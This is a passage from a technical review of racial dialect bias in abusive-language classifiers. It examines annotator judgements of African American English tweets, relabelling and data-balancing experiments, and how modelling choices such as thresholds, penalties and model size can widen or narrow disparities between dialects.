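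Two topics, both full of swearing, were common in tweets labelled abusive. One contained words such as "b\*tch" and the "-a" form of the n-word, and was strongly associated with AAE. Many of its most typical tweets did not seem abusive to the researchers, including one that complained about having to go to Mississippi. The other mixed personal attacks, angry outbursts and pornography, and was somewhat less common in AAE. Annotators therefore labelled swearing outside AAE as abusive too, but the AAE topic seems to include a lot of swearing that isn't part of an attack on anyone. As in the 2019 audit, the dialect model may exaggerate the association with AAE.

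### Swear words or grammar

If swear words account for most of the disparity, annotators and developers could concentrate on a fairly short list of words, but if grammar does, the problem affects the whole dialect. Harris and colleagues found that replacing words sharply reduced the number of flags. They also tested grammar by listing words and phrases typical of four kinds of AAE grammar and comparing tweets that contained them with all 50,000 tweets in their AAE collection.

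The transformer trained on the Davidson data labelled 28.5% of all the tweets offensive. It gave that label to 28.3% of tweets with AAE auxiliary verbs, a category that includes "finna", 27.9% of tweets with markers such as the habitual "be", and 28.7% of tweets with markers such as "ain't". The fourth category had only 138 tweets. The results were similar for the model trained on the Founta data, which labelled 19.9% of all tweets abusive and between 20.3% and 21.7% of those in the four categories.

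So a word like "finna" probably does less harm in practice than in the worked example, and swear words and reclaimed slurs do more. But Harris and colleagues only compared AAE tweets with other AAE tweets, since all the tweets had a score of at least 0.9 for AAE. If a model penalised the grammar of the dialect in general, both groups could have high rates and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. They recommend comparing AAE constructions with their SAE equivalents.

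### From labels to classifiers

Sap and colleagues also trained recurrent networks with pretrained word embeddings on the Davidson and Founta data. They report that other classifiers gave the same findings in preliminary experiments. The table shows how often the networks applied a label to tweets that annotators had not given that label.

| Training data | Label wrongly given | AAE | White-aligned |
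|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta | normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers often labelled harmless tweets in AAE as offensive or abusive, while in white-aligned English they more often treated problem tweets as harmless. The table measures errors against the annotators' judgement, so it leaves out any harmless tweets that the annotators had mislabelled.

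The team then applied the classifiers to two other sets of tweets. On the Blodgett tweets, the average predicted probability of the "offensive" label was 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. On tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, it was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. The gap is smaller when tweets are grouped by the author's race instead of by dialect, perhaps because many African Americans tweet in AAE only some of the time or not at all.

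### Telling annotators about the dialect

Correlations cannot show whether annotators misread tweets or the tweets really are more offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they kept the tweets the same and varied what annotators were told. In each condition, they collected five new crowdworker judgements for each of 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets. One group saw only the text, as in most annotation projects. Another also saw the dialect the model had inferred, and a third saw the author's likely race. Workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

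| Information given | Offensive to me | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| text and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| text and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend anyone. Only information about race had a significant effect on whether the workers themselves took offence.

This is the strongest evidence that labels depend on more than a tweet's text. However, besides learning a fact about the author, the workers read in the instructions that the "-a" form of the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE, so some may simply have applied that rule. Sap and colleagues add that about 75% of the workers were white and that some may have answered leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The team also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment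 does not show how much those labels would reduce the disparity in a model's decisions.

According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2022 study found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members did to content aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to content aimed at Asians. The researchers suggest that outsiders may be especially alert to harm against groups that get more attention in the United States. The study examines whom a post targets, not its dialect, so it is only indirect evidence on AAE.

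Dialect is more central to *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, in which annotators labelled emotions in tweets. Members of the community saw more of every emotion than outsiders did, except disgust, which outsiders saw more often in tweets with many AAE features. The final labels used only community members' judgements.

Chance and colleagues found near-chance agreement between annotators, which suggests that choosing annotators from the community will not produce a single correct answer. They favour modelling the differences between annotators over taking a majority vote.

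### Whether the labels reflect real differences

These correlations do not prove that the labels are biased. The AAE tweets in these datasets may contain more insults, which annotators recorded correctly. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, but acknowledge that testing this would take a deep understanding of social norms about swearing.

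The datasets' definitions strengthen the objection. Founta and colleagues defined abusive language as strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language that uses profanity. If AAE tweets contain more swearing, some of the extra "abusive" labels may be correct under that definition.

The experiment with dialect information partly answers this, because the tweets were the same in every condition. When workers knew the dialect, the share of AAE tweets they thought could offend anyone fell by more than nine percentage points. But about a third of the judgements were still "yes", and a change in labels doesn't show which labels were right. So misreading probably explains some of the difference, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

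Another reply is that a dataset built by searching for slurs and swear words can contain more abuse in AAE than in SAE even if abuse is equally common in both dialects across the platform. A model trained on it would still misclassify ordinary AAE tweets, as the football classifier misclassified ordinary tweets about sport.

Friendly swearing may fit the definition of "abusive" or "offensive", but it does not harm anyone in the way that harassment does. A platform that removes posts based on these labels will penalise people who swear among friends. The fault then lies in the categories, not in how annotators read the tweets, but the model still learns this fault from the labelled data.

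### Changing the data and keeping the model

If biased data cause the disparity, training the same model on better data should reduce it. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* using identity terms, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" that name a group. Their model for Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

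They traced this to the training data, in which "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A model that matched this rate would treat the word as a strong sign of toxicity, even if the labels were accurate.

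The team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that comments containing each overrepresented term were toxic no more often than comments in general. They also balanced the data by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They retrained the same type of neural network on this data and, as a control, trained another version with 4,620 random passages.

The models were tested on thousands of template sentences containing identity terms. The false positive equality difference across the terms dropped by 29% with the chosen passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed, with AUC going from 0.960 to 0.959. Because the architecture was the same and the control got the same amount of extra text, the improvement must come from the content of the added passages. However, most of the unevenness remained, and template sentences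 are much simpler than real comments.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, changed labels instead of adding text. They combined the abusive and hateful tweets in the Founta data into one "toxic" class, then had the language model GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had labelled the original toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the original's label to non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets (12%). Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

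They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the corrected data. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on the original data, on a random third of it, and on the third that was hardest for a model to learn. The table gives the false positive rate for AAE tweets, measured against the original labels, and the share of tweets flagged in the survey data.

| Training data | False positive rate, AAE | African American authors | White authors | Ratio |
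|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| 954 labels changed | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Changing the labels reduced the false positive rate for AAE by about a quarter and narrowed the gap between authors from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. F1 fell only from 92.3 to 91.6, and that loss is hard to interpret because the test tweets kept their original, possibly biased labels. The ratio fell to 1.53, but this is weaker evidence than the narrower gap. Training on a random third of the data, with no corrections, lowered the ratio to 1.60, so some of the fall could be chance.

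The method is flawed because it can remove reclaimed words before the classifier evaluates a tweet. In one example, GPT-3 replaced the "-a" form of the n-word with "guy", which in effect treats the disputed word as harmless. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice. They recommend human-written translations and annotators who speak AAE.

The experiment supports the view that labels cause part of the disparity, but it is a weak test of whether better labels would remove it. The correlation between AAE and the toxic label fell only from 0.41 to 0.35, so most of the suspected cause was still in the data. A weaker association between dialect and labels also does not guarantee a smaller disparity between authors, since the correlation was only 0.29 in the hardest third, yet the model trained on it had the highest ratio in the table.

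## What the learning method adds to the data

A bag-of-words model contains no information about any word before training, so if it learns to associate "finna" with abuse, the association must come from the labelled posts. Shuffling the labels at random among the posts and retraining the model would remove the association, apart from chance correlations. This is the best argument for using a simple model to examine the data, and for why Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber expect the bias to come from the training data.

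An association can come from the training data, but the data alone does not determine how large a disparity the classifier produces. Researchers also choose a vocabulary, a penalty, class weights and a decision rule, and these choices can make the gap between two dialects wider or narrower in the classifier's predictions than in the labels.

### How a threshold can widen a gap

Suppose a training set has 100 posts in each of two dialects, and annotators labelled 60 abusive in the first and 40 in the second. The model can tell the dialects apart but has no other informative features. It therefore gives every post in the first dialect a probability of 0.6 and every post in the second 0.4, matching the labelled rates. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags all 100 posts in the first dialect and none in the second, even though annotators labelled only 1.5 times as many posts abusive in the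 first dialect as in the second.

Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the system flags nothing above 0.6 and everything below 0.4. A system that flagged a random 60% of posts in the first dialect and 40% in the second would reproduce the labelled rates, but it would agree with the annotators on only 52% of posts. Flagging every post in the first dialect and none in the second gives 60% agreement, so a developer who wants accuracy would choose that rule even though it amplifies the gap.

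Now suppose a richer model can also detect a pattern that depends on how words combine, such as whether an insult is aimed at someone. The pattern occurs in 80% of the posts labelled abusive and 20% of the others, in both dialects. In the first dialect, the model gives posts with the pattern a 0.86 probability of being abusive and posts without it 0.27. In the second, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.14. A threshold of 0.5 now flags exactly the posts with the pattern.

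| | First dialect | Second dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled abusive | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Flagged by the simple model | 100 | 0 |
| Flagged by the richer model | 56 | 44 |
| False positive rate, simple model | 100% | 0% |
| False positive rate, richer model | 20% | 20% |

Both models were trained on the same posts and labels. The richer one matches the annotators' labels on 80% of posts, and its flag ratio of 1.27 is lower than the ratio in the labels. So a simple model's bias doesn't reliably measure the bias in its training data. When the model can't separate abusive from harmless posts within a dialect, it may rely on the dialect itself.

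A more complex model helps only if it can use a better clue than dialect. If the pattern occurred in 55% of abusive posts and 45% of harmless ones, the richer model would also flag everything in the first dialect and nothing in the second. The example is also extreme because real datasets contain strong clues, such as swear words. The audit's Davidson classifier had an F1 of 0.92 for offensive tweets, so it can't have depended mainly on dialect. The risk of relying on dialect is greater for classes that are hard to detect, such as hate speech.

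Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove a related result about decisions such as college admissions. They define a simple score as one that combines applicants who differ and gives them all their average score. If fewer applicants from a disadvantaged group have strong qualifications, then for every simple score there is a more complex one that selects better applicants and admits more of the disadvantaged group. For example, a college that stops reading essays hurts disadvantaged applicants who write well. If that group's essays are weaker on average, the college also gains a reason to use group membership to predict the quality of essays it hasn't read.

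Dialect words can provide a similar clue when a model can't detect whom an insult targets. But the theorem is about averaging over groups of applicants, which logistic regression doesn't do, and it assumes that the averages reflect applicants' true qualifications. It also establishes only that some more complex score is better, so a particular complex model could still be worse.

### Vocabulary, penalty, class weights and F1

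The audit kept at most 10,000 n-grams per dataset. If a dialect is rare in the training posts, or its speakers spell a word in several ways, many of its words may be left out of the vocabulary. This can keep a harmless word from getting a positive weight, but it can also make swear words count for more. In scikit-learn, length normalisation comes after the vocabulary limit is applied, so only words in the vocabulary count towards a post's length. In a ten-word post whose words have equal TF-IDF values before normalisation, each word gets a value of 0.32 if all ten are in the vocabulary, but 0.5 if only four are. A swear word with a weight of 4 then adds 2.0 to the log-odds instead of 1.3, which roughly doubles the predicted odds of abuse.

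Splitting and stemming words can introduce further errors. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that, in linear regression, noise in the features alone can give two groups different errors.

The penalty has its strongest effect on rare words. At the best weights, a word's weight is proportional to a sum over the posts that contain it, so a word with few posts can't get a large weight. Suppose a model gives posts with a certain swear word a probability of 0.73, and a friendly dialect word such as "bruh" appears only beside that swear word, always in posts labelled harmless. With α = 1 and the other weights fixed, two such posts give "bruh" a weight of −0.60, and the probability falls only to 0.60. Forty such posts give it a weight of −2.81, and the probability falls to 0.14. At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the friendly posts when there are two of them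 but not when there are forty, although the annotators labelled all of them harmless.

The same mechanism limits the damage when annotators mislabel a few posts that contain a rare dialect word. A stronger penalty therefore helps a dialect if the weights on its rare words mostly push scores towards abuse, and hurts it if they mostly push scores away from abuse.

Developers usually use class weights to help a model find a rare class. In the "finna" example from the previous section, the unpenalised model gave a post with "finna" but no "damn" a 0.25 probability of being abusive. Counting each abusive post four times in training raises that probability to 0.57, and raises the probability for a post with neither word from 0.10 to 0.31. At a threshold of 0.5, the system now flags every post with "finna" but no "damn", and still flags no posts with neither word. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 without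 the weights would have had the same effect.

The audit's description of training doesn't mention class weights, but its scores suggest that the authors used them for some datasets. Recall divided by precision equals the number of posts a classifier assigned to a class divided by the number the annotators assigned to it. This ratio is 0.53 / 0.32, or about 1.7, for hate speech in the Davidson data and about 1.3 for hateful tweets in the Founta data. Without class weights, a model usually assigns a rare class less often than the annotators did, as the Golbeck classifier did with harassment. If the authors used weights, the audit's hate speech rates of 4.9% and 1.9% partly reflect that choice, and the ratio between them may too.

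The audit used the penalty with the best average F1, but when harmless posts are scarce, a model can wrongly flag many of them and still have a high F1. About 76% of the Davidson tweets are offensive, so a model that labeled every tweet offensive would have an F1 of 0.86 for that class, not far below the audit's 0.92. If 1% of posts were offensive, the same model would have an F1 of 0.02. F1 also ignores dialect, so a penalty that scored 0.001 higher would be chosen even if it produced a much larger disparity.

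### Weak features and oversized models

Two lines of research explain how training can amplify patterns in the data. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), Leino, Black and colleagues define amplification as predicting a class more often than it occurs. Removing some of it would reduce accuracy, as in the threshold example. If 75% of cases belong to one class and the two classes are half a standard deviation apart, the most accurate classifier assigns about 99% of cases to the larger class.

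They also found an avoidable kind of bias in logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time. With too little data, this method gives weakly informative features too much weight. If most of these features point to the same class, together they make the model predict that class too often. On an artificial dataset with two equally common classes and 1,000 weak features, nearly all pointing to one class, the model predicted that class 24 percentage points too often.

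Dialect words could act as weak features of this kind. If a post contains eight of them and each adds 0.15 to the log-odds of abuse, together they raise the predicted probability from 0.30 to 0.59, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. Someone inspecting the model would not find any single weight alarming.

It is uncertain how much this affected the audit. Leino and colleagues measured how often models predicted a class overall and did not compare dialects. The effect shrank with more training data and was weaker with L-BFGS, another common training method. On a text dataset about PCs and Macs, the excess was only 1.6 points. An L1 penalty cut the excess from 24.1 to 5.7 points on the artificial data but raised it from 23.1 to 35.5 on a medical dataset, so it was not a reliable remedy.

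Making a model larger can raise its error on some groups even as its average error falls. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) examined models with more than enough parameters to fit every training example. In one experiment, neural networks classified hair colour in photos where most blond people were women. As the networks grew, their average error fell, but the error for the worst-affected group rose from 25.6% to over 60%, even though training gave extra weight to small groups. Logistic regression showed the same pattern on images of birds. The error for the worst-affected group was 26.6% with 90 features, but at least 42.4% in models large enough to fit all the training images.

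Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of exceptions a model has to memorise. A large network can fit the photos of men by treating men as not blond and memorising the few blond men, but this fails on new photos of blond men. Harmless AAE tweets could be the exceptions in abuse data. Annotators labelled 84% of the AAE tweets in the Founta dataset abusive or hateful, so a large model could learn to treat the dialect as abusive and memorise the tweets labelled harmless.

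The audit's simple model may not be small in this sense, because on the Waseem data it could have more weights than there are training tweets. Its penalty limits memorisation. But when Sagawa and colleagues strengthened the penalty in their oversized models, the worst group's error fell and the average error rose, so a researcher who chooses the penalty by average score may choose one that is too weak for a small group.

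Amplification can occur even when neither group is small. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compared one linear regression with an L2 penalty, trained on two groups, with a separate regression for each group. Even when the groups were equally large, the joint model could have a wider gap in error between them than the separate models did, especially when it had more parameters than examples and about as many features as examples. A strong penalty removed this effect. The theory assumes roughly normally distributed data, so its exact predictions may not hold for word counts.

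Training one model on two groups together can also narrow the gap between their error rates. When Subramonian and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the labels on red digits and 25% on green ones, a network trained on both colours had similar error rates for each, while networks trained on one colour each had very different error rates. The cleaner labels on the red digits helped the joint network classify the green ones. Joint training is less likely to help if annotators repeatedly make the same mistake about a dialect, because the model can learn that mistake as a rule.

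*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that as the capacity of image classifiers increased, bias amplification first fell and then rose. These results don't support a simple rule that larger models are more or less fair.

### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to separate these causes. They split each group's expected error into noise (*N*), statistical bias (*B*) and variance (*V*). The gap between two groups is then

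Γ = |(*N*₁ − *N*₂) + (*B*₁ − *B*₂) + (*V*₁ − *V*₂)|

Statistical bias here means that the type of model fits the data poorly, which is different from bias against a dialect. The table's examples apply the terms to abuse detection.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | error that remains with the best possible use of the features | a reclaimed slur from an unknown writer | collect other information, such as the conversation |
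| Statistical bias | error because the model's typical prediction differs from the best one | an insult that depends on "not" | use a more flexible model |
| Variance | error because predictions change with the training sample | a dialect word that appears in only a few posts | collect more posts |

If the noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap between them without new information or extra error of another kind. Chen and colleagues also warn that ordinary regularisation may not make a model fairer, because it can lower variance while raising statistical bias for one group. When two models use the same data, the noise is the same for both, so any difference between their gaps comes from statistical bias or variance.

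Whether an error is attributed to the data or the method depends on what counts as the input. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes noise as a property of the data and statistical bias as a result of modelling choices. Dropping a word from the vocabulary adds to statistical bias if the input is the whole tweet, but counts as noise if the input is the list of 10,000 features, which makes a modelling choice look like a fault in the data.

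In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model much like the audit's, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the TF-IDF values of 10,000 words from clinical notes, to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Error rates among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Some gaps between groups shrank with more training data. In another experiment, on predicting income, the gap between men and women in false negatives fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. But the researchers estimated that a gap of about eight percentage points in false positives would remain even with unlimited data.

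Whether a patient died doesn't depend on an annotator's judgement. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis, so it can't detect mistakes that annotators consistently make about African American English (AAE).

### Equally accurate models that treat groups differently

*Model multiplicity* occurs when several models perform about equally well but behave differently. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) formally defines it as two models differing by no more than a set amount on every chosen performance measure but by more than a set amount on another measure. That other measure could be the false positive gap between dialects.

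*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Such models could treat new applicants differently, but no test on the original data would show this.

Multiplicity also weakens reading (b) of the audit's claim, that an outside researcher could use a simple model to estimate the disparity of a system they can't inspect. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) found that a model built to copy another can match its outputs on average but make errors on different demographic groups. A logistic regression trained only on the same labelled posts isn't trained to match the other system's outputs, so we have less reason to expect its errors to fall on the same people.

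*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues from multiplicity that when a model has a disparate impact, developers can almost always find a less discriminatory one that performs equally well. This is a reason to search for such a model, but it doesn't establish how much disparity the search would remove. An abuse classifier's performance is also usually measured by its agreement with the annotators, so biased labels could make a fairer model look worse.

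### Whether bias is a data problem

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, criticises the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. Correcting the data requires knowing in advance which features cause harm, and having full labels for protected attributes such as race and for all their proxies. Hooker considers this infeasible for most real datasets. Model choices are often easier to change, and they matter most for rare features because standard training objectives reward average performance.

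Hooker cites experiments with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. When researchers limited the influence of individual examples and added noise during training, accuracy fell disproportionately for people who tweeted in AAE. Compressing a model can also do more harm to groups that are rare in the data. Hooker adds that blaming the data lets model designers treat bias as somebody else's problem.

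Those who emphasize the data as the source of bias can accept much of this. Most of Hooker's examples involve groups that the data underrepresent, and correcting the imbalance can remove the harm. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded most of their photos to make all groups the same size, larger networks no longer did worse on the groups that had been small. A large network trained on 3.4% of the photos had an error of 15.1% on its worst group, compared with 25.6% for the best model trained on all of them. The two models' average errors were almost the same. Chen and colleagues argue that developers should deal with small samples and missing information by collecting data, because constraining a model to be fair can make it less accurate.

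Labelling errors are the best argument for blaming the training data. A model can't detect from biased labels alone that they are biased. Developers can train it to flag both dialects at similar rates, but to know whether that is right they need trustworthy labels or an assumption that abuse is equally common in both. A more capable model may even increase the bias. In research reported by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Nyarko and two colleagues argue that giving more information to models that predict risks, such as reoffending, can hurt when the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one. An annotator's label is also a stand-in, for abuse, and a model that recognises AAE grammar as well as vocabulary might predict the annotators' mistakes more accurately.

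Correcting the labels doesn't always remove all the bias the method adds. In the "finna" example, the penalty left the word with a small positive weight even when every label was correct.

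## Experiments that change the model and keep the data

To find out how much of a disparity comes from the method, researchers can train different models on the same labelled posts and compare how the models treat the two dialects. In the notation above, this keeps *D* fixed and changes *A*. Few of the published experiments include both a linear model and a neural network. Others compare neural networks with one another, or keep the same network and change its loss function.

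### Linear models and BERT on the same tweets

Halevy, Harris and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*. They trained three logistic regressions and BERT on the Davidson tweets and on the Founta tweets. One regression used single words and word pairs as features, another used TF-IDF values, and the third used GloVe pretrained word embeddings. They merged the labels into two classes, so "toxic" covers hateful and offensive tweets in the Davidson data, and abusive and hateful tweets in the Founta data.

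They also built two larger collections. The first combines toxic and harmless tweets from the Davidson, Founta and Golbeck datasets with the racist and sexist tweets from Waseem and Hovy. The second separates hate speech from everything else. They counted a tweet as AAE if it scored at least 0.6 on Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model. They trained each model ten times with different random seeds, which fix random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

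The table gives the averages over the ten seeds. The flag ratio is again the AAE flag rate divided by the SAE rate.

| Data | Model | F1 | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, SAE | Flag ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, toxic | n-grams | 0.968 | 30.8% | 20.6% | 1.20 |
| Davidson, toxic | TF-IDF | 0.926 | 84.6% | 60.4% | 1.11 |
| Davidson, toxic | GloVe | 0.933 | 52.3% | 42.1% | 1.18 |
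| Davidson, toxic | BERT | 0.979 | 30.8% | 10.8% | 1.23 |
| Founta, toxic | n-grams | 0.878 | 23.5% | 3.6% | 3.40 |
| Founta, toxic | BERT | 0.896 | 22.9% | about 4% | about 3.3 |
| Combined, toxic | n-grams | 0.867 | 38.5% | 5.4% | 2.90 |
| Combined, toxic | TF-IDF | 0.780 | 47.3% | 6.5% | 3.12 |
| Combined, toxic | GloVe | 0.787 | 61.5% | 10.6% | 2.75 |
| Combined, toxic | BERT | 0.890 | 30.0% | 4.6% | 2.85 |
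| Combined, hate | n-grams | 0.368 | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.32 |
| Combined, hate | TF-IDF | 0.234 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 2.16 |
| Combined, hate | GloVe | 0.181 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.95 |
| Combined, hate | BERT | 0.522 | 3.5% | 2.4% | 1.23 |

On the Davidson data, BERT wrongly flagged about half as many harmless SAE tweets as the n-gram model did, but just as many harmless AAE tweets, so the false positive gap between the dialects grew from 10 to 20 percentage points. If these rates are accurate, the better model reduced false positives only for SAE writers.

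The AAE rates are calculated from very few tweets. The Davidson test set contains 502 AAE tweets, and annotators labelled all but about 13 toxic. A false positive rate of 30.8% is four tweets out of 13, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Training with ten seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run was tested on the same 13 tweets. The Founta test set has about 17 harmless AAE tweets, and the published rates for the combined toxic data are consistent with a group of only 26 such tweets. When the team raised the dialect cut-off to 0.8, the Davidson test set seems to have had no harmless AAE tweets left.

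The SAE rates are more reliable because they are based on hundreds of tweets or more. So BERT probably made fewer mistakes on SAE in the Davidson data, but the experiment can't show whether it also made fewer on AAE.

The two bag-of-words models differed from each other more than the n-gram model differed from BERT. On the Davidson data, the TF-IDF model's false positive rate was 54 points higher than the n-gram model's for AAE and 40 points higher for SAE. The training method may explain this gap. Halevy and colleagues trained their linear models in small steps, with a learning rate of at most 0.002. TF-IDF values are usually smaller than counts, so the TF-IDF model needs larger weights, and training may have stopped before they grew large enough. The model would then tend to predict the most common class, which in the Davidson data is "toxic". If so, the difference between this model and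 BERT mostly reflects poor training of the linear model.

The same model had the flag ratio closest to 1 on the Davidson data, but only because it flagged about 99% of AAE tweets and 89% of SAE tweets. A platform that chose its classifier by this ratio would pick the one that wrongly flagged the most tweets in both dialects.

For toxic language, the n-gram model and BERT have similar flag ratios, and both are close to the ratios in the labels. In the Davidson data, annotators labelled 98% of AAE tweets and 80% of SAE tweets toxic, a ratio of 1.23. BERT's flag ratio is also 1.23, and the n-gram model's is 1.20. The labels have a ratio of 3.2 in the Founta data and 2.6 in the combined data.

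This supports reading (b), that the size of the disparity stays about the same whatever the method, but less strongly than it seems to, because the result is partly arithmetic. A model that agrees with the annotators on almost every tweet must flag each dialect about as often as they did. High agreement is easy to achieve here because the test tweets come from the same collections as the training tweets. On tweets from elsewhere, such as those in the 2019 audit, two accurate models could differ much more.

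When agreement is low, a model can exaggerate the difference between dialects in the annotators' labels, as the hate speech results show. Annotators labelled 8% of AAE tweets and 7% of SAE tweets hateful, a ratio of about 1.1. The TF-IDF model found fewer than one in five of the hateful tweets, yet it flagged AAE tweets 2.2 times as often as SAE tweets. BERT found almost half of the hateful tweets and flagged AAE tweets 1.2 times as often. This fits the argument in the previous section that a model may rely on dialect when it can't detect the abuse. GloVe doesn't fit this pattern, because it had the lowest F1 and a ratio near 1, but its ratio varied widely between seeds.

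### BERT on the audit's two groups of tweets

In *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020) used BERT to repeat the audit's first experiment. They fine-tuned one version on the Davidson tweets and another on the two Waseem datasets combined. Then they ran both versions on 10,000 black-aligned and 10,000 white-aligned tweets, selected by the audit's rule.

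The table sets their results beside the audit's. For the Waseem rows, the audit's figures come from the Waseem and Hovy dataset alone.

| Training data | Class | Logistic regression, black-aligned / white-aligned | Ratio | BERT, black-aligned / white-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | hate speech | 4.9% / 1.9% | 2.6 | 5.8% / 2.6% | 2.2 |
| Davidson | offensive | 17.3% / 6.5% | 2.7 | 36% / 14.3% | 2.5 |
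| Waseem | sexism | 8.3% / 4.8% | 1.7 | 16.2% / 5.5% | 2.9 |
| Waseem | racism | 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.5 | 4.9% / 0.5% | 10.6 |

With the Davidson data, the two models have similar ratios, as reading (b) predicts. But the difference in percentage points is much larger for BERT. For offensive language, it is about 22 points, compared with 11 for logistic regression.

The Waseem results don't fit reading (b). BERT's ratio for sexism is much higher than the audit's, and for racism the direction reverses. Mozafari and colleagues took the racism result as a sign of bias in the trained model rather than in the dataset. Most of the AAE tweets that BERT had classified as racist contained words such as "b\*tch" or the "-a" form of the n-word. The n-word is almost absent from the Waseem datasets, so BERT could have learned very little about it from the labels. The researchers suspected that its association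 with racism came from BERT's pretraining.

The comparison is loose, partly because the audit assigned each tweet to one class and counted the tweets in each, while Mozafari and colleagues averaged the probabilities that BERT gave to each class. As with Ghimire's toxicity scores, a ratio of averages doesn't show how many posts a model would flag.

Mozafari and colleagues acknowledge that BERT assigned very few tweets in either group to the racism class. The audit's own racism rates are barely above zero, and a ratio of two such small numbers is unstable. Those rates may also be distorted by how the audit seems to have handled samples with no racist tweets.

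The two studies also prepared the text differently. The audit stemmed the words, while Mozafari and colleagues removed punctuation and shortened stretched words such as "yeeeessss". Because Mozafari and colleagues did not run a linear model on the bias test, differences in the ratios could come from BERT, the text preparation, the merged dataset or the averaging.

### Comparisons among neural networks

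Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Fairly Accurate*, trained three neural networks on the Davidson tweets: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns of words; a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads each tweet in both directions; and BERT.

| Model | Accuracy, SAE | Accuracy, AAE | Difference | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
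| CNN | 92.1% | 86.2% | 5.9 points | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| BiLSTM | 91.6% | 85.8% | 5.8 points | 14.9% | 8.0% |
| BERT | 94.3% | 88.1% | 6.1 points | 12.4% | 5.3% |

The accuracy gaps are almost the same, although the networks process text in very different ways. BERT had the lowest false positive rates in both dialects, but its rate for AAE was 2.4 times its rate for SAE, compared with 2.1 times for the CNN and 1.9 times for the BiLSTM. BERT's false positive rates in the table appear to come from the training tweets. On the test tweets, its rates were 13.3% for AAE and 4.6% for SAE, a ratio of 2.9, which happens to match BERT's ratio in Halevy and colleagues' experiment.

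Kovatchev and colleagues kept the layers that turn text into features fixed and trained only the final classification layer. Each model was in effect a simple classifier on top of ready-made features, so the experiment changed less than the models' names suggest. Full fine-tuning could produce larger or smaller differences between the networks.

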